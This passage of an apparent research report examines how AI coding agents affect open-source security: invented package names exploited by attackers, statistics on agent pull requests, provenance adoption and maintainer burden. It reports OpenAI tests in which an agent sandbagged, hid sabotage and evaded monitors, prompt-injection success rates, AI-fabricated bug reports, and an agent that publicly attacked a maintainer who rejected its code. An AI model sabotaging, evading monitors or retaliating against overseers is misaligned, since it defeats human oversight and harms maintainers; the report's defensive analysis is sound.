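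Shan cites an earlier study by Bagmar and Saraf, *Setup complete, now you are compromised* (2026), which tested whether coding agents notice the attack itself. They ran seven models in four agent programs on 12 scenarios involving well-known packages, where a suspicious name, source or version could reveal the danger. No combination of model and program detected a version with known vulnerabilities, and detection of other attacks depended on both.

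The failure with vulnerable versions should be the easiest to fix. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that a model doesn't normally learn of events after its training ends unless someone supplies the information. It can't recall a vulnerability announced last week. A vulnerability scanner can look it up, but would miss a new malicious package that nobody has reported.

### Package names that do not exist

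Sometimes the package is new because an attacker created it to match a model's mistake. A language model writes a package name by predicting likely text, and may not check that the package exists. If it has seen many packages with "date", "leap" and "utils" in their names, it might suggest "leap-date-utils" to a developer who asks for help with 29 February, even if there is no such package.

If an agent tries to install a package under an invented name that nobody has registered, the registry reports an error and no harm is done. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name, so the next agent that makes the same mistake installs the attacker's package. Attackers can find names worth registering by asking models many ordinary programming questions and collecting the invented names that recur.

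Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of invented package names in 2025, using 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. The average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones come from this study. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions. This consistency matters more to an attacker than the average rate, because registering a name is only worthwhile if other people's models will suggest it too.

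The models in that study wrote code without installing anything, so the rates measure how often a mistake gave attackers an opening, not how many machines ran malicious code. Newer agents can search a registry and correct a package name after a failed installation, so fewer of their mistakes should remain. Shan still lists invented package names among the ways attackers exploit coding assistants, but doesn't measure how often 2026 models produce them.

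Searching the registry also stops helping once an attacker registers the invented name. Until then, the search returns nothing and the agent can correct itself. Afterwards, it returns a real package, perhaps with a convincing description and valid provenance from the attacker's own repository. Even a low rate of invented names might be enough for the attacker. For illustration, if agents installed ten million packages a day and invented one name in 10,000, they would make 1,000 such mistakes daily.

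Defenders can use the same consistency. A registry could ask popular models common programming questions, collect the invented package names that recur and block them before anyone registers them. The registry would have to repeat this for each new model, but maintainers wouldn't have to do anything.

### Whether an AI reviewer notices a deliberate flaw

Maintainers can't control a stranger's agent, so they have to recognise harmful code when it arrives, perhaps with the help of another AI model. OpenAI has tested AI reviewers, which it calls monitors, for the related purpose of supervising its own agents. Some monitors read only an agent's written reasoning, and others also see its commands and their results.

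In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do deliberately poor work on 50 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring flagged fewer than half of these attempts when Astra wasn't told to hide what it was doing. When OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, the monitor flagged 2.1% of attempts, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught none of them.

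The 2.1% figure probably overstates the danger to an open-source project. Tests often catch code that fails at its task, and a maintainer can reject it without knowing whether the failure was deliberate. A backdoor hidden in a working change is harder to catch. OpenAI also tested hidden sabotage by giving Astra a secret sabotage task alongside an ordinary one. In one published example, Astra sabotaged the code with a small change that left its normal behaviour intact, and a monitor with access to the full context did not flag the change as suspicious.

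Monitors did much better when the misconduct required conspicuous actions. OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy storage system, and a monitor with access to everything caught every successful attack. A monitor with access only to the reasoning also caught every attack at first, but it missed more of them once Astra knew it was being watched. Some of the successful attacks after that point contained no written reasoning.

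An outside maintainer has less information than any of these monitors. Gooding notes that a maintainer will probably see neither the agent's original task nor the reasoning that led it to the project. That leaves the code and the conversation about it, which an attacker prepares most carefully. The company that runs the model is better placed to detect an attack. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, but the monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can finish before anyone intervenes. The monitoring also can't cover an attacker who runs an open model on private machines.

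OpenAI's experiments used an agent instructed to deceive, so they provide little evidence about careless contributions. An agent that misunderstood a problem has no reason to hide its reasoning or disguise the bug, and a reviewer who asks it to explain the change may find the mistake quickly.

Attackers can also target AI reviewers. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could redirect Astra towards actions such as stealing or deleting data. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27% for Sol. The improvement is substantial, but an attacker can make far more than 15 attempts.

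None of these experiments measures how well human reviewers perform. Models played the reviewers in AISI's simulations, so the results don't show how often a human volunteer would have given in to Astra's arguments. At myNetwork, a person caught the hidden code, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Maintainers need to know a reviewer's false-alarm rate (the share of honest changes it wrongly flags) as well as its detection rate, because a reviewer that flagged every change would catch every attack. When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

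Let b be the share of changes that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The number of false alarms for each true one is

f(1 − b) / (d × b).

Suppose 5 of every 10,000 pull requests are malicious, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 pull requests, it would catch 4.5 malicious ones on average and raise about 200 false alarms, or about 44 false alarms for each malicious pull request caught. These rates are invented, and the true share of malicious pull requests may be far lower.

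A project with 500 pull requests a year would get about ten alarms a year, but would wait more than four years, on average, for a real one. By then, the maintainer may have turned the reviewer off or got so used to dismissing its warnings that they dismiss the real one too.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. The last row uses the 2.1% detection rate from OpenAI's experiment to show what happens if an attacker knows how to avoid the reviewer.

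| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms per 10,000 changes | False alarms per 10,000 changes | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 200 | 44 |
| 100% | 2% | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 4.5 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2.1% | 2% | 0.1 | 200 | about 1,900 |

Cutting the reviewer's false-alarm rate to a tenth greatly reduces the burden, while making it perfect at finding attacks barely helps. AI tools may struggle to avoid false alarms. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that the tools exaggerate the severity of what they find, and sometimes report an attack that would work only if the attacker already had full control of the machine. They advise maintainers to write down which dangers matter to the project and which configurations it doesn't support. A reviewer with that information could leave out some irrelevant warnings.

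Another solution is to review only the kinds of changes that are more likely to be attacks. Suppose 80% of malicious changes, but only 5% of honest ones, touch build scripts, workflow files or dependencies. If the same AI reviewer examined only those changes, it would raise 3.6 true alarms and 10 false ones per 10,000 pull requests, or fewer than three false alarms for each true one. The project would miss 1.4 of the five attacks instead of 0.5. An attacker who knew the rule could also hide the code in an ordinary source file, unless the attack needed one of the watched files.

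Provenance checks largely avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether code looks suspicious. If every release of the date library has come from the same pipeline, a legitimate release without a provenance record should be very rare, so an alarm about a missing record would be worth investigating even if attacks were also rare.

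## What repositories and registries show about agent contributions and the use of controls

Public repositories record what agents contribute in ordinary situations, whereas controlled tests put them in unusual ones. Package registries show how many projects use the controls. Agents' merged changes have needed repairs somewhat more often than people's, but for most agents, projects have not reverted their changes more often. Provenance is common among popular packages but rare among others. Few users seem to have set up their tools to check it, and the data can't yet show whether it prevents attacks.

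### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, the dataset on which Ghaleb trained his detector. It contains 932,791 pull requests made by five agents in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Other researchers mostly use a more detailed subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, each with more than 100 GitHub stars.

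*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes a dataset built by searching GitHub for traces that agents leave by default. These traces were Devin's bot account, branch names starting with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

Only Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. If that developer renames the branch or turns off the co-author line, the search misses the pull request, which may then be counted in the human comparison group, as some were in Ghaleb's data. Misclassified pull requests make agents and people look more alike than they are.

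The agents missing from AIDev may also behave differently from those it includes. Anyone who uses an agent to attack a project has good reason to remove these traces, so AIDev can't show how often agents submit malicious code, but it's much better evidence about careless contributions.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev also doesn't separate pull requests an agent submitted by itself from those a person requested. An unknown share of the dataset's pull requests therefore didn't come from autonomous AI contributors in the strict sense.

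### Acceptance and review

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares the 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 that people opened in 810 of the same repositories. All the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. The table uses Kraishan's figures except for the time to merge, which comes from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. That paper's sample is smaller and covers projects with at least 500 stars up to June 2025.

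| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median hours to merge | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 0.3 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 2.2 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 17.2 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 2.4 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 6.9 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 3.9 | 11.5% |

Projects merged 71% of the agents' pull requests and 76% of people's. The agents' average depends mostly on Codex, whose merge rate varies by sample and was 65% in the earlier set of more popular projects.

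Copilot's rate may be low partly because it opens a pull request before finishing the work, so an abandoned attempt still counts as a rejection. Pull requests are also rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. Other common reasons were that somebody had already solved the problem or that the reviewers had lost interest.

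A fairer test compares the same people with and without an agent. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code and found that projects still merged the agent's pull requests less often than the developers' own.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 39.7% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's more detailed part drew a comment or review from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. At least three-quarters therefore had no recorded approval of the kind that SLSA's strictest source level requires, though projects did not merge all of these.

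AIDev has no review records for its human pull requests, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates for pull requests with and without signs of AI. It covers 2,135 repositories belonging to organisations with AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. These people already got less review than others in early 2024, when their rate was about 50% and none of their pull requests showed signs of AI.

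### What happens after a merge

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Codex's rate was about half the human rate, and Devin's was about a quarter higher than the human rate. To find reverts, Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to it. This method misses bad changes that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It may also count commits that reverted a different change to the same file, which could be why even the human rate is above 11%.

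Takerngsaksiri and colleagues instead looked for repairs. For each merged pull request, they listed later bug fixes in the same project that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days. For 50 cases, two of the researchers judged whether the bug fix repaired the pull request, and a language model classified the rest. In a check of 100 of the model's classifications, 90% of the repairs it had identified were genuine.

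In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the mistake also wrote about 70% of the repairs, so maintainers often didn't have to write the fix, but someone still had to decide whether to merge it.

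Of the five agents in Kraishan's data, Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest repair rate, at 5.5%. Both can be true because projects revert changes they don't want and repair those they want to keep. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on one number. It revisits its team's earlier finding that agents' code lasts longer than people's, and reports that the result changed with the way the team measured survival.

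### Security flaws and dependencies

Kraishan also searched the code in 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of risky pattern, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but this is based on 241 pull requests, which were also much larger than the others. Their median size was 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's pull requests.

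The results are reassuring about a few common mistakes but uninformative about sabotage, because a pattern search would miss most deliberate backdoors, including the full stop that Jia Tan added to disable a protection in XZ Utils. The search also doesn't establish whether an attacker could exploit what it finds.

The risk from agent contributions also depends on the kind of task. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, 2026) examined 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests to Python projects for changes that could break other programs. Agents introduced such changes less often than humans overall, in 3.45% of their pull requests. The agents' rate rose to 6.72% when they reorganised existing code and to 9.35% for routine chores, which a busy maintainer may be tempted to approve quickly.

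Agents rarely add new dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found them in 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests, and three-quarters of these specified a version. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 individual dependency changes, including updates and removals, in 33,596 agent pull requests. A few pull requests must account for a large share of these changes.

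When agents chose a dependency version, it had a known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. For 36.8% of them, the nearest safe version was a major upgrade, which may require changes to the rest of the program, compared with 12.9% for people. Scanning an SBOM can catch these vulnerable versions.

### A company that doubled its output

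The agents in AIDev are more than a year old. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has newer data from a software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company was labelling about 90% of them as AI-authored.

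He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer at the company rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests. This is encouraging, but it can understate the share of changes that are later reverted, because when output grows fast, many changes are counted before anyone has had time to find their faults. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or security incidents.

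Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

A volunteer project can't easily copy this. The company paid for AI tools without a spending limit and could assign more employees to review. If a change broke something, colleagues could ask its author to fix it, and the author could lose their job for being careless. Employees also mostly work on what the company wants. A stranger's agent may submit a feature that nobody asked for and never return to fix it.

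The company's code was also unusually well suited to AI tools. Developers who started using AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% rise in older repositories could have been due to chance. Many of the open-source projects that other software relies on, such as curl and XZ Utils, were created long before 2022. Since all the contributors were employees, the study provides almost no evidence about malicious contributions.

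### How common provenance and signed commits are

The newest figures for provenance seem to contradict each other because they have different denominators. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest version of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, the Rust registry. They found that 2.0% to 6.6% of these, depending on the registry, had provenance or a record of trusted publishing.

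Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found provenance on half of the popular npm packages that had at least four releases since April 2024. In one sample, this requirement excluded half of the popular candidates and 86% of those drawn at random. Most packages on a registry rarely change, so their maintainers have had few occasions to adopt anything new. PyPI (2025) counts uploads rather than packages, which gives more weight to projects that release often.

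*Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) scanned World of Code, an archive of public repositories, for signed commits, and *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined commit signing in 60 popular repositories.

| Measure | Share | Out of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance on npm | 51.4% | Popular packages with at least four recent releases | September 2026 |
| Provenance on npm | 25.9% | Random packages with at least four recent releases | September 2026 |
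| Provenance or trusted publishing, four registries | 2.0–6.6% | All packages, latest version | May 2026 |
| Attestations on PyPI | 17% | All uploads that year | 2025 |
| Signed commits, all public code | 17.6% | 5.87 billion commits | 2026 archive |
| Signed commits, 60 popular repositories | 9.65% | 399,520 commits, without those by bots or GitHub's website | April 2020 to December 2024 |
| Authors with a personal signing key | 0.74% | 62.6 million authors | 2026 archive |

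The last row explains the two above it. GitHub signs commits made through its website, so half of all authors have a signed commit without having a key. In the 60 popular repositories, the signed share was 33% before the researchers removed commits made by bots or through the website. Mockus did not count personal SSH keys, but SSH signatures make up only about 1% of signed commits. Copilot's cloud agent now signs all its commits, so a signature is more typical of that agent than of a human contributor.

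### How many packages rebuild identically

Debian and Nix, another system for building and distributing software, do best here. They run the builds themselves and keep a record of what went into each package. Solarin and colleagues describe the published reproducibility rates for both as high. The share of Nix's Python packages that rebuilt bit for bit rose from 27.6% in December 2017 to 98.3% in April 2023, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025). The share stayed above 98% for Perl packages but remained around 60% for Haskell packages.

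On language registries, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the result. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically, using only public information. The table shows the results for packages without provenance, 4,500 from each registry. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Matched, if finished | Matched, of all attempts |
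|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even these figures rely on a loose definition of a match, which allowed differences in timestamps, documentation or other parts that don't run. Fewer packages were identical bit for bit. The researchers also left out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry.

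The difficulty in reproducing packages was usually finding out which commit, tools and steps the maintainer had used. Randomness was rarely the problem, since two builds of the same package on the researchers' own machine were identical at least 93% of the time. In a closer look at 134 packages, the most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool or dependency. Sometimes the release pipeline had edited the source code after starting, so the provenance record listed the commit that triggered the release rather than the one that went into the package. A maintainer who uses these records to trace an agent's commits should allow for this difference.

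For now, a mismatch between an npm package and its rebuild is poor evidence of an attack. Almost half of the completed rebuilds failed to match, presumably nearly all for innocent reasons, and a user who rejected every mismatched package would have to avoid much of the registry.

The same gaps probably affect SBOMs. One package in the study, tidesurf, was built with version 3.2.3 of the Cython compiler, but its source files didn't specify a version, and the rebuild used 3.2.6. An SBOM made from those source files could not have listed the right version. Measuring the accuracy of SBOMs directly is harder, because it requires a reliable list to compare them with and many companies keep their SBOMs private. The vulnerable library missing from Radanliev and colleagues' SBOM is an example of such an error, but one project isn't enough to estimate how often these errors occur.

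### Whether anyone checks the records

pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has had an optional check since November 2025. It refuses a version whose evidence is weaker than an earlier version's, for example because the provenance is missing. This is close to what OpenSSF wants registries to do. In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories on GitHub that had turned it on. Companies may use it in private repositories too, but the number is tiny beside the 180 million repositories in the census of coding agents.

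The check also blocks legitimate releases. With version 10 of pnpm, it stopped the installation of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023 for people still using an old version. Of the repositories that use the check, 994 now exempt that release.

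Legitimate releases without provenance are not especially rare. Of 188 packages that had ever had provenance or an attestation on a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without it. Comparing signer identities between releases raises even more alerts if the comparison is too strict. When Santos-Grueiro compared every detail of the signer's identity, 75.8% of packages triggered an alert, mostly because the certificate names the branch or version tag. Ignoring that part reduced the share to 13.9%.

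### Whether the controls prevent compromises

Santos-Grueiro also reviewed every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Of these, 289 (17.5%) had provenance or trusted publishing before the attack.

Comparing this 17.5% with the share of packages that have provenance more generally does not show whether provenance protects against attacks. Provenance looks protective when the comparison is with popular, active npm packages, half of which have it, but dangerous when the comparison is with all packages on any of the four registries, where at most 6.6% have it. Both comparisons are biased. Attackers prefer popular packages, which are also more likely to have provenance, and this makes the control look worse than it is. Projects with money and staff are also more likely to have provenance, but they may protect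 their accounts better and notice attacks sooner, which could make the control look better than it is.

Timing also complicates the comparison. npm began to accept provenance only in early 2023 and PyPI in late 2024, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on reproducible packages, so many of the attacked packages had little time to adopt it. Some projects adopt a control because of an attack. The Python project litellm did this with attestations, so a survey today would count it as a protected project that attackers had compromised. A few large campaigns also dominate the total, and allowing for this, the 17.5% could be anywhere from 6.5% to 43.9%.

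Solarin and colleagues show how much such differences between projects can matter. npm packages with provenance were much easier to rebuild than others, but most of this advantage remained when the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the provenance. Provenance itself added 1.5 percentage points, while other differences between the projects accounted for 24.5 points. A similar comparison for attacks would have to follow the same projects before and after they adopted a control, and it would need a great many projects because attacks are rare.

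Santos-Grueiro provides more direct evidence by reconstructing 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. pnpm's check would have flagged 17 of the releases, all from packages that already had provenance or attestations. For 15 of those 17, the attacker could have avoided the check with the access they already had, for instance by using a genuine record from their own repository. The check also can't help when attackers take over a project's pipeline. The advisories include 119 malicious versions published through the project's own trusted publisher, presumably including TanStack's 84.

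Refusing any release less than a day old would have worked better, keeping out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because someone usually noticed the attack within hours. A delay works only if other people install or scan the package first, and a day would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks. The replay covers only releases that attackers published with stolen credentials, so the results apply to an agent that steals a key but not to one that persuades a maintainer to merge its code.

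The records also helped after attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for analysing images, in December 2024. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* reports that responders could work out what had happened because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. The first two malicious versions had come through the project's own workflow. The next two had no attestation, because the attackers had uploaded them directly with an old token that nobody had revoked.

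## What the controls and the agents cost volunteer maintainers

The old token at Ultralytics still worked because nobody had revoked it. Revoking a token takes about a minute, but somebody has to remember that it exists, and in many projects that person is a volunteer with little time. The four controls add some chores like this and remove others. Agents add a much bigger chore because maintainers have to read what they send.

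### How much time volunteers have

Tidelift surveyed maintainers in mid-2024 and reported the main result in the title *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* (Gooding, 2024) puts the sample at 437 and warns that the security of critical software depends on a small number of maintainers who work alone. Tidelift sold a service for paying maintainers, so it had an interest in showing that they need money, and people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. The survey also predates most of the growth in agents' contributions.

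The maintainers in Tidelift's survey spent about 11% of their time on security, up from 4% in 2021. DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* reports that 78% of unpaid hobbyists work on their projects ten hours a week or less. For someone who works ten hours, 11% is 66 minutes a week. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it.

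### Which chores the controls add and remove

Maintainers only have to turn on two-factor login or register a trusted publisher once, and they can do either in one sitting. Other work keeps coming back, because keys expire, pinned dependencies fall out of date, reproducible builds stop matching when a tool changes, and every contribution has to be reviewed.

| Work | When it comes up | Effect of the four controls |
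|---|---|---|
| Setting up trusted publishing with provenance, or a step that makes an SBOM | Once | They create it |
| Looking after publishing tokens | Continuing | Trusted publishing removes most of it |
| Looking after signing keys | Continuing | Personal keys create it, and Sigstore's short-lived certificates avoid it |
| Pinning versions and investigating builds that don't match | Continuing | Reproducible builds create it |
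| Reading, testing and discussing a change | Every contribution | They barely change it |
| Finding the affected releases after an incident | Rarely | Provenance, signatures and SBOMs shorten it |

Unpaid maintainers seem to keep up best with one-time tasks. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* compares the practices of paid and unpaid maintainers in a Tidelift survey. Two-factor login was almost as common among unpaid maintainers (68%) as among paid ones (76%). The gap was twice as wide for static analysis, in which a program searches the code for mistakes (59% and 75%), and for providing fixes for vulnerabilities (54% and 70%). Both of these need ongoing attention. Pay may not fully explain these gaps, since the projects that can pay someone are probably also larger and better organised.

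Adoption of the controls follows the same pattern. Provenance, which a pipeline can produce automatically, is far more common than personal signing keys, apparently because maintainers adopt a control more readily when the work is automated.

### An illustrative week

In an invented example, a volunteer has ten hours a week for a project and receives ten pull requests from agents that week, each of which takes 20 minutes to review. The reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes, a third of the volunteer's project time, whether or not the agents signed their commits. Provenance and rebuilding don't shorten the reviews either, because they apply after the merge. An SBOM comparison might save a few minutes on a pull request that adds packages.

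The volunteer saves much more time if fewer pull requests need reading. If four of the ten fail automated tests and the volunteer ignores those, the reviews take two hours. If all ten come from two accounts and the project lets each account have only two open at once, four arrive at first, and reviewing them takes 1 hour and 20 minutes. The other six may arrive later if their senders decide they are worth the wait.

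Vulnerability reports take longer to evaluate than most pull requests. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours for each report, so a single difficult one could use up most of the time a volunteer has for the project that week.

### curl's false reports and then its accurate ones

curl already has many of the controls. In slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists signed commits and releases, reproducible releases, strong two-factor login for everyone who can commit, and build jobs with read-only permissions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, also describes the project's maintainers as drowning.

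From April 2019, curl offered a bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and an outside programme paid more than $100,000 in rewards. Over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability in the early years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, largely because people were submitting reports that AI models had made up. One such report, shown in Stenberg's slides, described a flaw in a nonexistent function and included an invented record of the crash.

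Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive. Reports then fell substantially, but curl had also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, so ending the payments may not explain the whole drop. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and reports soon returned in large numbers, but most were now accurate. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports had been practically gone since spring. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a similar improvement across open source in the first months of 2026.

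The improvement did not reduce the work. In April, curl received a report every 20 hours on average (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 18 April). For several days in October, it received about ten a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 24 October). Even at one hour each, the low end of Aniszczyk and colleagues' estimate, ten reports a day would take 70 hours a week. Accurate reports also take longer to handle, because a maintainer has to decide whether the bug is a security problem, fix it, find out when it appeared and write a public notice.

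Critics of AI have told Stenberg to ignore these reports. He refuses because the vulnerabilities are real and ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

Stenberg can work on curl full-time because some companies pay for support, but *curl 8.23.0* describes membership of curl's security team as an unpaid volunteer role. In *The pressure*, he writes that he is working more than ever, that his wife has voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he worries about his teammates.

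### When someone else finds the bugs

In late October, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. On 5 November, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
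| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Anthropic's system found 41 real problems, an impressive number for a project that people and machines have searched so thoroughly. But curl's maintainers had to turn the findings into separate public issues, assess each one and write most of the fixes. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. The fix suggested in the completely wrong finding would have replaced safe code with code that contained the reported vulnerability. A rushed maintainer who trusted the scanner might have accepted that change.

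curl had a better experience with Aisle, a security company that also searches code with AI. Aisle's work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, but its employees also contributed several dozen commits, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *A curl audit by Aisle*. The difference for curl was that Aisle's staff shared the work that followed a discovery. Aniszczyk and colleagues likewise urge anyone who reports a vulnerability to include a proposed fix and a test, which they say can save a maintainer hours.

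Since 26 October, curl, one of the most careful open-source projects, has handled vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before a fix is released, but he accepts the risk because the maintainers can't keep up otherwise.

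### Pull requests that nobody wanted

Apache DataFusion, a database engine, has the same problem with pull requests. It had about 300 open in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of people opening their first pull request there more than tripled between June and October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) mentions one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the project, used to feel that he owed each contributor a careful review because they had made an effort too. He found it deeply demotivating when he could no longer give those reviews.

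*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop", "AI spam" or something similar. It found 1,786 up to July 2026, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January to 335 in July. Projects closed 98% of them without merging, half within about six hours.

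These pull requests were in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. Raskin and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound, because most projects have no such label and a maintainer can close a bad pull request without labeling it. Some of the flagged contributions may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI.

Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the closures. The most common stated reasons were that the contributor had broken the project's AI policy (141), that the change made no sense (122) or that it looked AI-generated (117). Maintainers suspected malicious code in three. These counts are consistent with most unwanted contributions being careless, but they don't measure how many were attacks, since a well-made attack would not look like low-quality AI output.

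*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used trends from 2023 and 2024 to predict what would have happened in 294 widely used projects in 2025 without the spread of AI tools. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 27,000 extra over the year. The share they merged was 1% lower than predicted overall, but 18% lower for people who contributed just once. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed to these differences.

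Some maintainers are pleased with the AI contributions they receive. Miguel de Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that early AI fixes hid symptoms or were wrong, but that over the past year most have come close to what the project needs. People who once only reported bugs now send a patch as well. He still finds it infuriating when someone pastes his review comments into a chatbot and sends back the answer.

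### The agent that attacked a maintainer in public

Maintainers who refuse an agent's work can face public attacks. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, for an issue marked as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved the issue for people, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent behind the account, which ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

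Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with quotations he had never said or written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki reproduces Shambaugh's summary of what the operator told him. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack.

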